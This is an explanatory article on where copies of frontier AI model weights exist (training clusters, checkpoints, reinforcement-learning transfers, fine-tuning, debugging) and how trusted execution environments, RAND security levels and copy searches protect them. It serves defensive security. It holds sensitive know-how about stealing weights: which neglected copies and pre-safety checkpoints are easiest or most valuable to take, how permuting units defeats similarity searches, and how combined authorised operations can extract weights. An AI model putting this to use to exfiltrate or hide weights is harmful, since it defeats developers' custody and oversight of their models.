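# Copies of frontier model weights outside trusted execution environments

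## Model weights, copies and trusted execution environments

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A large language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights in a long, fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, called its architecture, and turns the result back into text. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time, often keep the weights to themselves and sell access instead. A customer sends a query to the company's servers, which run the model (a step called inference) and return only the answer.

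A server with a trusted execution environment can produce evidence, signed by its own hardware, that it holds the weights in memory that even its operators are not meant to be able to read. But the same weights also exist elsewhere, and a thief needs only one copy. The cluster that trained them has one, and there may be more in backups, on research machines, or on a forgotten disk.

### Why a stolen copy cannot be recalled

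*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running it. It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, but that is far less information. An engineer can leave with it memorised, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

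Stealing weights means copying them, so the developer still has its own file and may not notice the theft. A company can change a leaked password, but it can do little to disable stolen weights because they run on hardware it does not control. Usage monitoring, query filters and account bans all run on the developer's servers, so they do not affect a copy run elsewhere. The thief can also make more copies. RAND (2024) counted at least one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time "irreversibly leaked", and pointed to press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

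### How large a copy is

The storage that a set of weights takes up follows from a simple product:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one learned number, and the bytes per parameter depend on how precisely the file records it. For a model with one trillion parameters:

| Precision | Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 2 TB |
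| 8-bit | 1 | 1 TB |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 0.5 TB |

One trillion parameters is a realistic figure. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude developer Anthropic, puts the largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters.

The lower rows matter because a thief can take less than the full file. Rounding each weight to fewer bits produces a derived copy, an altered version that keeps most of the model's abilities. RAND notes that 4-bit versions still perform decently, and that in some architectures even a quarter of the weights might give an attacker dangerous capabilities. It advises developers setting limits on outgoing data to assume that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory. For the 2 TB model, that means 200 GB or less.

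Size gives some protection, since moving terabytes over a network takes time and someone may notice. One of RAND's examples allows up to 50 approved researchers 1 GB of output a month each. If all 50 conspired, they would need 40 months to extract 2 TB, 10 months for the 4-bit version and 4 months for 200 GB. But this only helps when such a limit applies to the copy. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data, nineteen times the size of the 2 TB model, through an access token that granted more access than intended. The data included backups of employees' workstation disks.

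### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encrypting the weights works well in two of the three states that data can be in, at rest and in transit. Data at rest sit on a disk or tape, where encryption prevents a thief from reading a stolen drive, provided that the key is stored elsewhere. Data in transit move over a network, where encryption prevents an eavesdropper from reading them. Both techniques are mature, and RAND expects them even of organisations with modest security.

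Data in use are harder to protect. To answer a query, a server reads the encrypted file, obtains the key, decrypts the weights into memory, and passes them to the accelerators that do the arithmetic (usually GPUs, chips built to do many multiplications at once). Matrix multiplication requires the actual value of each weight, and encryption replaces those values with random-looking numbers that would produce nonsense. The machine therefore has to hold a plaintext copy, which anybody with access to the memory can read without a key.

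Homomorphic encryption could in principle let a machine run a model without decrypting its weights, because it allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers that gives the correct answer once the result is decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not mature enough for the scale and speed that AI inference requires. Until it is, every machine that runs a model in the ordinary way holds the weights unencrypted while it runs, however carefully the company encrypts the data on its disks and cables.

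### Trusted execution environments, attestation and custody

A trusted execution environment (TEE) limits which people and programs can read unencrypted model weights. On an ordinary server, the core of the operating system and any administrator who controls it can read all of the memory. A TEE is a hardware-isolated area whose memory neither can read, and the hardware also disables debugging features that would reveal what a program is doing. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the usual mechanism, in which an encryption engine encrypts data before it enters memory and decrypts it only when it is needed for the computation. Accelerators can work differently. In one design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the weights are stored unencrypted in the accelerator's own private memory, and the hardware blocks all outside access. The Confidential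 Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body, uses the term "confidential computing" for protecting data in use with such environments. RAND wrote in 2024 that the TEEs then available in GPUs did not guard against physical attacks.

Someone at a distance cannot see whether a server really has a TEE, or what runs inside it. Attestation addresses this. It is a hardware-signed statement of which software and configuration a TEE is running, and it includes a measurement, a cryptographic hash that serves as a fingerprint of the software and changes if the software changes. According to ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from France's national cybersecurity agency, attestation lets users verify that their workload runs unmodified in a genuine TEE. A model's owner can make the decryption key for the weights conditional on a satisfactory attestation, an arrangement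 known as key release. (RAND's guide also applies the word to assurances about a model's fairness or performance, which is a different matter.)

Custody is control over every usable copy of the weights, so that only authorised people and programs can read them. A TEE is a feature of one machine and an attestation describes one machine, but custody depends on everything that an organisation and its contractors have ever copied. Usable copies include fine-tuned or compressed versions, which keep most of the model's abilities, and any encrypted backup whose key is stored on the same server. An encrypted file whose key no longer exists anywhere is not usable, because nobody can run it.

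### RAND's security levels and environments

The framework people now use to discuss these matters comes from the 2024 RAND report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They compiled 38 ways of stealing weights and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers that a system can likely stop. SL1 is enough against amateurs. SL5 is meant for the few operations that the most capable states give top priority, and RAND considered it out of reach in 2024. The report lists security measures for each level, including all those from the levels below. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

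A later RAND report extends the scale from model weights to algorithmic insights, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that run trained models.

The 2024 report also names five environments in which weights need protection:

- model training
- research on trained large models, such as fine-tuning
- internal deployment, where the company uses its own model
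- public API deployment, where customers query the model over the internet and may fine-tune it
- on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model itself

The same weights may well be in all five at once, with different staff, different software and different habits in each.

### Additional, less secure copies

RAND calls one of the 38 attack vectors "Additional (Less Secure) Copies of Sensitive Data". It belongs to a category of attacks that bypass the primary security system, in this case by looking for a less well-guarded copy.

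RAND distinguishes two ways such copies arise. Some are made deliberately, such as backups or research teams' local working copies, but the security team either does not know about them or has not invested in securing them. Others remain by accident. Training leaves behind checkpoints (saved states of the run) and other files, and a researcher may forget a copy that was meant to be temporary, so that nobody knows it exists.

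The report's real-world examples involve data other than model weights. A thief took a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop, which held records on 17.5 million people. Attackers found backups of user databases that Uber kept in a less secure environment outside production. Several companies disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB device containing confidential security plans in the street. These cases show that organisations with plenty of reason to be careful lose track of copies, but they don't show that anyone has stolen frontier weights in this way.

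RAND then estimated how likely each class of attacker is to succeed, on a scale from 1 (up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). The scores for additional copies are as follows.

| Attacker class | Rough resources for one operation | Level meant to stop it | Score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | 2 | 20–40% |
| Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | 2 | 20–40% |
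| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3 | 3 | 40–60% |
| Leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | SL4 | 5 | Over 80% |
| Top cyber-capable institutions, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | 5 | Over 80% |

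The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with about SL1 security, and an attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if further steps remain. For both reasons, the scores are not the odds that a given AI company loses its weights. They are rough averages of expert opinion rather than measurements, and they cover every condition needed for success, including whether the weakness exists. Taken literally, a score of 5 means that the experts expected more than four in five such companies to have a badly secured copy that a capable state could find.

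A useful comparison is the attack vector that RAND calls penetration of physical hardware security, which is closer to what someone attacking a TEE by hand would have to do. RAND scores it 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3. The comparison isn't quite fair, because for that vector RAND assumes that the victim has the hardware defence in question, but it suggests which vector a sensible attacker would try first.

RAND concludes that an attacker can still steal the weights if less secure copies exist, even when a system's security is otherwise comprehensive. Attack vectors are often independent paths to the same file, so strong security on one path does not make up for weak security on another. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has one well-protected server with a 1 percent chance of theft and ten neglected copies with a 5 percent chance each, all independent. The chance of losing the weights is 1 −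 0.99 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 41 percent. Making the server perfectly secure would reduce that to about 40 percent, while deleting the ten copies would reduce it to 1 percent.

At security level 2 (SL2), RAND already recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, and that they either prevent stray copies or regularly search the network for them. It calls this centralisation a prerequisite for many other forms of security. RAND adds confidential computing to these controls only at SL4, although the experts it consulted overwhelmingly agreed on its importance.

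Most public work on confidential computing for AI models concerns the servers that answer queries, which cover at best some of RAND's five environments. Anthropic describes the aim as showing that data are readable only within servers that "can prove themselves trustworthy". Its white paper with Pattern Labs covers only the inference computation, and warns that insecure backups of the weights may defeat their confidentiality. A backup tape or a file that a researcher forgot to delete has no TEE and produces no attestation, which leaves open what proof about an inference server can show about the other copies.

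## Weights in training clusters and checkpoints

Copies of a model's weights exist long before any server uses them to answer a query. Training starts by setting every weight to a random number, and a copy made then is worthless because anybody can generate random numbers. The training program then repeats one step many thousands of times. It runs the model on a batch of text, measures how wrong the predictions are, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error (the gradients), and adjusts all the weights slightly. The weights gradually become valuable, and unless the cluster runs inside TEEs, they sit in its memory in plaintext throughout training.

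### How many copies a training cluster holds

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives unusually detailed figures for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Anyone can download that model's weights, but developers who keep theirs secret publish much less about their clusters. The model has 405 billion parameters, so one copy at 16-bit precision takes 810 GB. Meta trained it on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, with 80 GB of memory each and eight to a server. Each server therefore has 640 GB of GPU memory, too little to hold even the weights.

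Meta divided, or sharded, each copy of the weights in two ways. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within each layer among the eight GPUs of a server, and pipeline parallelism splits the layers among 16 servers. One copy therefore occupies 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs, with about 6.3 GB on each.

The other GPUs hold further copies. In data parallelism, each group of GPUs has its own copy of the model and works on a different part of the batch, and the groups combine their gradients at the end of the step. For very long texts Meta added context parallelism, in which several GPUs divide one text among themselves. As Chu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*, explain, those GPUs also share the same parameters, so each of them needs its own copy of the same piece. The number of full copies is then:

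full copies = number of GPUs ÷ (tensor-parallel size × pipeline-parallel size)

| Text length per sample (tokens) | GPUs | Tensor | Pipeline | Context | Data | Full copies in GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,192 | 8 | 16 | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 8,192 | 16,384 | 8 | 16 | 1 | 128 | 128 |
| 131,072 | 16,384 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 128 |

At full size the cluster held 128 copies of the weights, about 104 TB in total. Meta could also have split the weights across the data-parallel groups, with each GPU fetching missing pieces from other GPUs as needed. According to Chu and colleagues, the team decided against this because the extra traffic would have slowed the run and the model already fitted into memory.

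An attacker inside the cluster needs the weights from one server in each of the 16 pipeline stages to assemble a full set. Each stage has 128 servers with identical copies of its weights, so the attacker can take whichever copy is easiest to reach.

A newer training run has fewer copies but the same structure. Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 Nvidia B300 GPUs and sharded the weights across groups of 128, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). That implies 16 groups with one full copy each.

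### The master copy and the optimizer state

The copies counted so far are working copies at 16-bit precision. Training usually also needs a more precise copy, because a single step changes each weight very little. In the common 16-bit format BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1. Rounding would erase many updates this way, so the training program keeps a 32-bit master copy, applies the updates to it, and rounds the result to refresh the working copies.

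The program also needs optimizer state, the running statistics that determine how far each weight should move. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two such numbers per weight, one for the average gradient and one for the average squared gradient. Leaving out the gradients themselves, which the program recalculates at every step, the training state comes to:

| Part of the training state | Bytes per parameter | 405 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
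|---|---|---|---|
| Working weights (16-bit) | 2 | 0.81 TB | 2 TB |
| Master weights (32-bit) | 4 | 1.62 TB | 4 TB |
| Average gradient (32-bit) | 4 | 1.62 TB | 4 TB |
| Average squared gradient (32-bit) | 4 | 1.62 TB | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 5.67 TB | 14 TB |

The last three rows add up to 12 bytes, six times the size of the working weights. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same ratio for Adam. Other optimizers need less. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training with methods that keep only one running average, which would reduce the total to 10 bytes if nothing else changed.

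Meta split the optimizer state across the data-parallel groups. If that state included the master weights, as is usual, the cluster held one master copy in addition to the 128 working copies. Some systems keep more master copies. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training framework that limits how far this splitting goes for part of the model. Beyond that limit, extra groups of GPUs calculate the same update redundantly, and each group presumably needs its own optimizer state.

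A thief can ignore most of a 14 TB training state, because the model itself is only 2 TB. Rounding the master copy gives the working weights, and the running averages are useful only for continuing the training.

### Why failures force frequent checkpoints

GPU memory loses its contents when the power fails or the training program stops, so the program regularly saves a checkpoint to storage. A checkpoint usually contains the model and the optimizer state, according to *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), which describes a recent training system. The paper's test cases include an internal model with 2 trillion parameters, whose checkpoint would take 28 TB by the arithmetic above.

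How often a training run needs to save checkpoints depends on how often it is interrupted. All the GPUs in a large run work in lockstep, so a single failure may force the whole job to restart. Over 54 days of Llama 3 training, Meta counted 466 interruptions, an average of one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unplanned, and Meta attributed about 78 percent of those to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

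After a failure, the job resumes from the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since. If failures occur at random moments, each one wastes half the checkpoint interval on average. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, 419 failures would waste about 105 hours, or 8 percent of the 54 days. With one every five minutes, they would waste about 17 hours, or 1.3 percent. Meta reports more than 90 percent effective training time, which leaves less than 10 percent for lost work, restarts and all other delays, so it had good reason to aim for more frequent checkpoints.

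Meta wrote the checkpoints to Tectonic, its distributed file system, which for this run had 240 PB of storage on 7,500 servers with solid-state drives and could sustain 2 TB per second. At that speed, a 5.67 TB training state takes about three seconds to write. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 1 MB to 4 GB of saved state per GPU. Dividing 5.67 TB evenly among 16,384 GPUs gives 0.35 GB each, which is within that range. The system could have held about 42,000 such checkpoints if it had held nothing else.

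Figures from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, suggest that interruptions also happen outside Meta. Wan and colleagues recorded 38,236 explicit failures on the company's training platform in three months, along with thousands of cases in which jobs hung or slowed down without a clear error. Engineers also stopped jobs 9,582 times to change code or data. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days.

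### Checkpoint copies in other machines' memory

Saving to remote storage is slow, so checkpoints are typically saved every 30 minutes, or 100 training steps, according to Wan and colleagues. A faster method is to copy the training state from the GPUs into the same server's CPU memory, then let the GPUs continue training while a background process writes the copy to storage. *GoCkpt* (2025) reports that Google did something similar for PaLM, with memory snapshots every ten minutes and full saves less often.

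A snapshot in a server's own memory is no use if that server fails, so the system also needs a copy elsewhere. ByteDance's system stores backups in the memory of other machines in different parallel groups, so that one fault is unlikely to destroy both the original and the backup. When a server fails, its replacement can fetch the missing piece from a nearby machine rather than from remote storage. The system let ByteDance save a checkpoint at every training step with less than 0.9 percent overhead.

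With one local snapshot and one backup of each piece, the cluster's CPU memory holds two more complete training states. They are kept for reliability, and each step's copies replace those from the previous step. But they add to what a developer has to protect, so confidential computing for training would need to cover CPU memory and the network between servers as well as the GPUs.

### How retention rules determine what remains

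Checkpoints in storage last longer. The training process doesn't remove them, so the developer has to decide which to delete. *TierCheck* (2026) presents a system that manages checkpoints from saving to deletion. It uses "watermark-driven reclamation", which normally means that the software deletes old files once storage passes a set level of fullness. Such a rule keeps the disks from filling up, so the number of copies of the weights that survive depends on how much space there is.

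Engineers also have reasons to keep old checkpoints:

- A faulty chip can produce wrong results without an error message. Wan and colleagues note that one corrupted gradient can contaminate the update for every machine in the job, so the newest checkpoint may be spoiled too.
- After changing the code, engineers at ByteDance sometimes go back several steps on purpose, to confirm that the new version reproduces the old results exactly.
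- When training becomes unstable, a common remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batch of data that caused the trouble.

In a hypothetical but plausible example, a developer trains a trillion-parameter model for 90 days and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, for a total of 4,320 checkpoints. Under its retention rule, the developer keeps the latest ten, the last one from each of the final 14 days, and the last one from every seventh day of the run.

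| Rule | Checkpoints that match | Not already counted |
|---|---|---|
| Latest ten | 10 | 10 |
| Last of each day, final 14 days | 14 | 13 |
| Last of every seventh day | 12 | 10 |
| Total | | 33 |

This schedule deletes more than 99 percent of the checkpoints but still leaves 33, which take up 462 TB. Twenty-three of them are from the last two weeks. Rules designed for recovery keep mostly recent checkpoints, which are also closest to the finished model.

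If the deletion job stopped working on the first day, all 4,320 checkpoints would remain and take up about 60 PB. That is a quarter of the storage Meta had for Llama 3, so a well-equipped developer might have enough space for the whole run. Smaller systems do run out of space. ByteDance recorded 2,755 incidents of insufficient disk space in three months, although Wan and colleagues do not say how many involved checkpoints.

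There is relatively little security guidance on this kind of clean-up. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists secure storage as a control in all four phases of a system's life (design, development, deployment and operation). It lists decommissioning only under design and operation, although the checkpoints accumulate during development.

### Reinforcement learning creates inference copies

After pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, developers often continue with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training machines adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, which works best with different software and a different arrangement of the weights than training does, so many developers use separate machines for the two. The machines generating attempts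 need the current weights, so the training machines repeatedly send them updated copies.

*WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) tests a faster way of doing this at Meta. The largest test used Kimi-K2, a model with 1.03 trillion parameters and 2.05 TB of weights, on 64 servers with eight H100 GPUs each. Half the servers trained the model. The other half formed eight inference engines of four servers each, and each engine held the full weights. The cluster therefore had at least nine complete copies in GPU memory, one for training and eight for inference.

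The paper gives the transfer time for this model only as 2.12 times the theoretical minimum, but that minimum can be calculated from its formula. The slowest step is sending data to the inference servers. Each server needs about a quarter of the model, or 0.51 TB, and can receive 400 GB per second, so this step takes at least 1.3 seconds or so. Multiplying by 2.12 gives roughly 2.7 seconds to replace eight copies of a trillion-parameter model.

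*fabric-lib* (2025) reports weight transfers in 1.3 seconds for models of up to a trillion parameters, and says existing frameworks can take tens to hundreds of seconds. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a smaller setup that sends about 260 GB after every training step. The times in the table are not directly comparable because the hardware and precision differ.

| System | Weights | Training side | Generating side | Time per update |
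|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FlashNext-RL* | About 260 GB | Not directly comparable | 24 GPUs in 6 engines | 15–18 s |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2.05 TB | 256 GPUs | 256 GPUs in 8 engines | About 2.7 s (calculated) |
| *fabric-lib* | Up to 1 trillion parameters | 256 GPUs | 128 GPUs | 1.3 s |

The number of copies depends as much on the software as on the hardware. Before the team replaced its transfer method, Meta's internal framework moved the weights into CPU memory on the training side. Each generating server then assembled the entire model in its own CPU memory, even if its GPUs needed only part of it. In a cluster like the one for Kimi-K2, the old method would create 32 more full copies. WeightBridge avoids these copies in its fastest mode, but it also has modes that stage weights in CPU memory so that training and generation can continue during the transfer.

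Other designs leave weights in intermediate files or buffers. The system in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) exports a snapshot from the training machines, converts it to the layout the inference machines require, and loads it. Each inference machine finishes its current batch before loading the new snapshot, so for a while different machines hold different versions. The exported snapshot is itself a usable copy of the weights, and operators have to make sure it is deleted afterwards.

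These transfers also make a model's size less of a protection against theft, because moving terabytes is routine inside a reinforcement learning cluster. In *FlashNext-RL*, the network can carry the full 260 GB from one machine to another in about 0.7 seconds, and most of the 15 to 18 seconds is spent gathering, converting and loading the weights. A limit on outgoing data has to be applied at the edge of the cluster, because the machines inside it constantly exchange traffic that looks like theft.

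A training cluster can use more GPUs for inference than for training. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two to three times as many GPUs for inference as for training, with new weights sent to the inference GPUs every two training steps. Reflection AI, an American developer, used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning on its 501-billion-parameter model Beam. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), up to 8,576 of them generated attempts and up to 1,920 did the training. If, for illustration, each inference copy used eight GPUs, the cluster would hold up to 1,072 inference copies.

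Those machines may also be more exposed. Training now includes tasks such as web browsing and software engineering. Jiang and colleagues point out that generation for these tasks depends on sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), containers and external services. A server that holds the full weights therefore exchanges data with systems that run code written by the model or fetch material from outside.

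### Which checkpoints are worth stealing

A thief would usually prefer a late checkpoint, because the developer has already paid for more of the training. Someone who steals a checkpoint 90 percent of the way through pre-training has to pay for only the last tenth, and the optimizer state makes it easier to resume training.

Training no longer naturally ends with pre-training, however. Reflection found that Beam kept improving as more computing power went into reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau. For a model like that, a checkpoint from late in reinforcement learning is worth more than one from the end of pre-training, and a thief who stole the earlier checkpoint would find it hard to do the remaining training without a large cluster.

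A thief who wants help with an attack might choose a checkpoint from before safety training, because it has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Developers tend to do this training late. Meta did Llama 3's safety training during post-training, the stage that follows pre-training, so all the pre-training checkpoints came before it, although Meta had already filtered some unsafe material from the data.

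Llama 3's checkpoint from before post-training is less restrained than the finished model but also less useful, because the same post-training taught the model to follow instructions and use tools, and improved its coding and reasoning. The earlier checkpoint also saves only some of the work of removing refusals, since whoever holds the finished weights can try to remove them with further training. A developer that protected only its pre-safety checkpoints would therefore still be exposed.

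The most attractive target may be a checkpoint that has the skills added late in training but little of the refusal training. For Beam, Reflection trained an "agentic expert" for coding, web search and other practical tasks, and later combined it with other expert versions of the model. If a developer does most of its safety training in a separate version or after the merge, the unmerged expert would have nearly all of the capability and little of the refusal training. It is unclear whether this was true of Beam's expert.

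A half-trained checkpoint can be worth keeping even when it is no longer needed for the main training run. To judge the quality of new data, Meta took a version of its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from halfway through training and trained it on another 40 billion tokens, less than 0.3 percent of the roughly 15 trillion in the full training set. This was more efficient than running separate experiments for every small dataset.

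## Copies for research, fine-tuning, evaluation and debugging

A developer's staff work with a model's weights from before training ends until long after the model goes on sale. They adapt the model to new tasks, study how it works, test what it can do and trace faults in the software that runs it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an industry task force preparing for SL5, lists four activities whose systems need direct access to the weights: training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour). The people who use those systems don't necessarily need to read the weights themselves, but giving a researcher the whole file is often the easiest way to get the work started.

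Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although she expected them to confine the weights to data centres over time. She also estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but noted that there are no public figures to check this against. These remarks are hard to reconcile, because RAND already requires developers to keep weights only on servers at SL2, so a company with a copy on a laptop falls short of that level however good its other defences are.

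### Full copies and adapters in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so it produces a complete new set of weights. For a trillion-parameter model, each variant adds another 2 TB. A team that tries ten datasets and keeps all the results has ten more usable copies.

Adapters are a cheaper method. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it:

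W′ = W + B × A

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, such as 16. The correction needs r × (d + k) learned numbers, compared with d × k in the original matrix. For a square matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, that is about 524,000 numbers instead of 268 million, or 0.2 percent. If the same ratio held throughout the trillion-parameter model, one adapter would take about 4 GB.

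| Ten variants of a trillion-parameter model | Full fine-tuning | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for the variants | 20 TB | 40 GB |
| Usable without the original model | Yes | No |
| Additional complete copies in storage | 10 | 0 |

A thief can do very little with an adapter alone, but the machine that trains it holds the original weights in memory because it has to run the whole model at every step. Engineers may also do the addition in the formula once and save the merged model, which is simpler to run. This creates a complete derived copy and eliminates the saving in the last row of the table. Adapters reduce the number of copies only if nobody merges them and the teams share one running model instead of each loading their own.

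Customers can fine-tune a model without receiving any weights. They upload examples and then query the tuned model over the internet, while the weights and the adapter stay on the developer's servers.

### Interpretability, evaluation and research sandboxes

Interpretability researchers mostly study activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates as it processes text. They record these numbers, look for patterns that correspond to particular concepts, and change some of the numbers to see how the answer changes. With some methods, they also examine the weights directly, for example to find which parts of one layer feed which parts of the next.

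Recording activations produces a lot of data. The largest Llama 3 model has 126 layers, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers per token. At 16-bit precision, storing only these numbers takes about 4.1 MB per token, or 4.1 GB for a thousand-token text. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to run their preferred analysis software on the machine that holds the weights, rather than send that much data across a network for every experiment.

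Evaluation usually needs much less access. A tester can measure how well a model writes code or answers chemistry questions by sending it text and scoring the replies. The company still has to load the model somewhere, and it may want to test dozens of checkpoints and variants, but the tester doesn't need to read the weights of any of them.

Some tests create new copies of the weights. A thief could train a stolen model to stop refusing requests, so a developer that wants to know the worst case may have to do the same to its own model first. This produces a modified copy with the full capability of the original and fewer restraints, which the developer has little use for after the test.

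Whether a research sandbox contains weights depends on its design. If the program in the sandbox sends its queries to a separate inference server, the sandbox holds no weights and can run untested code with fairly low risk to the weights. If a researcher loads the model into the sandbox to modify it, the untested code runs beside a plaintext copy. Thiergart and colleagues would keep experiments that AI models carry out themselves off the machines that hold the weights. RAND's SL3 similarly bars devices that store weights from running less secure applications.

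### Debugging and protected memory

Fault-finding tools work by showing an engineer what is happening inside a program:

- A debugger pauses the program at a chosen point, called a breakpoint, and displays what is in its memory.
- A profiler measures where the program spends its time, partly with performance counters, circuits that count events such as memory reads.
- A memory dump is a file containing the program's memory, which engineers can examine after a crash.

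The memory of a machine that runs a model includes weights. An ordinary crash dump copies the CPU's memory to a file, and other tools can do the same for accelerators. If a company spreads a 2 TB model over four servers and takes a full dump of each, the four files together contain the whole model. The files will probably be named after the program that crashed, so a search for files labelled as weights would miss them.

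TEEs disable debugging tools such as memory dumps and performance counters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone could use these tools on an accelerator to get around its protection. A memory dump exposes the contents of memory directly. Performance counters reveal patterns in how a program uses memory, from which an attacker may be able to infer some of what it is processing. A TEE that let engineers freely read a program's memory from outside would protect very little, because a thief wants to do the same thing.

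An engineer whose program fails inside a TEE can still debug it in several ways. The program can write selected facts to a log. If the hardware offers a debug mode, the engineer can restart the program in it, but this removes the TEE's protection. The engineer can also reproduce the fault on an ordinary server, using random numbers in place of the real weights. This works for many crashes and memory shortages because a matrix of random numbers takes up as much space as a matrix of trained weights.

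Debugging with random weights works less well when the fault depends on the weights' values. If a model gives slightly wrong answers on one type of chip, or its calculations overflow on certain texts, random weights may not reproduce the problem. Speed can also depend on the values. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, the weights determine which sub-networks are busy. For faults like these, the quickest solution is to load the real weights on an unprotected machine and attach the usual debugging tools.

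RAND's description of current practice suggests that people often work this way. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives full access to the weights, and so fails all of its proposed SL3 rules for using them. The temptation to copy the weights is probably greatest during an outage, when customers are waiting and a safer test could take a day to build. Someone also has to remember to delete the copy afterwards.

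### Why file searches miss derived copies

A company that has lost track of its copies can search for them. The simplest method is to hash the official weights file and every file on the network, then look for matches. A good hash function almost never gives two different files the same result, so a match is strong evidence of a copy.

The absence of a match is much weaker evidence. Changing one bit of a 2 TB file gives a completely different hash, although the model will almost certainly behave as before. Fine-tuning the model or rounding its weights to 4 bits also changes the hash. So does saving the model in another format or splitting it into a different number of files, even if every weight stays the same. Research and engineering teams routinely make such changes, so a search for exact matches is likely to miss many of the copies that matter.

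By comparing the weight values instead, the company could find many derived copies that a hash search would miss. If the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve and someone rounds them to the best 16 evenly spaced values, the correlation between the original and the 4-bit version is about 0.99. Unrelated models would normally have a correlation near zero. Light fine-tuning also leaves most weights close to their original values.

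A similarity search works only if the program can read each file and recognise its format, which it can't do if the copy is in an encrypted archive. It also needs reference data from the original weights, and that data needs protection too. Somebody who wants to hide a copy can reorder the units within each layer and adjust the neighbouring layers to match. The model gives the same answers, but the numbers are in different places, so a position-by-position comparison fails. Similarity searches are therefore better suited to finding forgotten copies than deliberately hidden ones.

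RAND's security levels reflect this difficulty. At SL2, researchers may copy weights to another server, but at SL3 employees cannot freely make new copies. Instead, they work with the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations, which may hold separate copies for training, research and production.

### Software interfaces that restrict copying

RAND proposes that authorised users access the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult. It gives three alternatives, and every copy of the weights must be behind at least one of them.

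With certified functions, the security team reviews a small set of operations and lets users call only those. For ordinary inference, the function takes text and returns tokens or their probabilities. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two functions for trusted researchers. One takes the numbers that represent an input text and returns the final layer's output. The other takes gradients for the final layer and returns gradients for the inputs. With these, a researcher could train something that sits before or after the model, such as a learned prefix to every prompt. If an experiment has to change the model's own weights, software behind the interface would presumably make the changes.

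It is hard to certify that a function is safe. RAND gives the example of code that reads one weight at a time. At a million calls per second, it could copy a trillion weights in less than 12 days. A function that lets users define the loss, the measure of a model's error, is also dangerous because they could set it to the value of one weight, then the next, and so on. Thiergart and colleagues describe the general problem as a composition attack, in which someone combines individually authorised operations to extract data. They write that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. One approach they consider promising is to allow only larger, combined operations that someone has verified as safe both alone and in sequence, although this makes the software harder to build.

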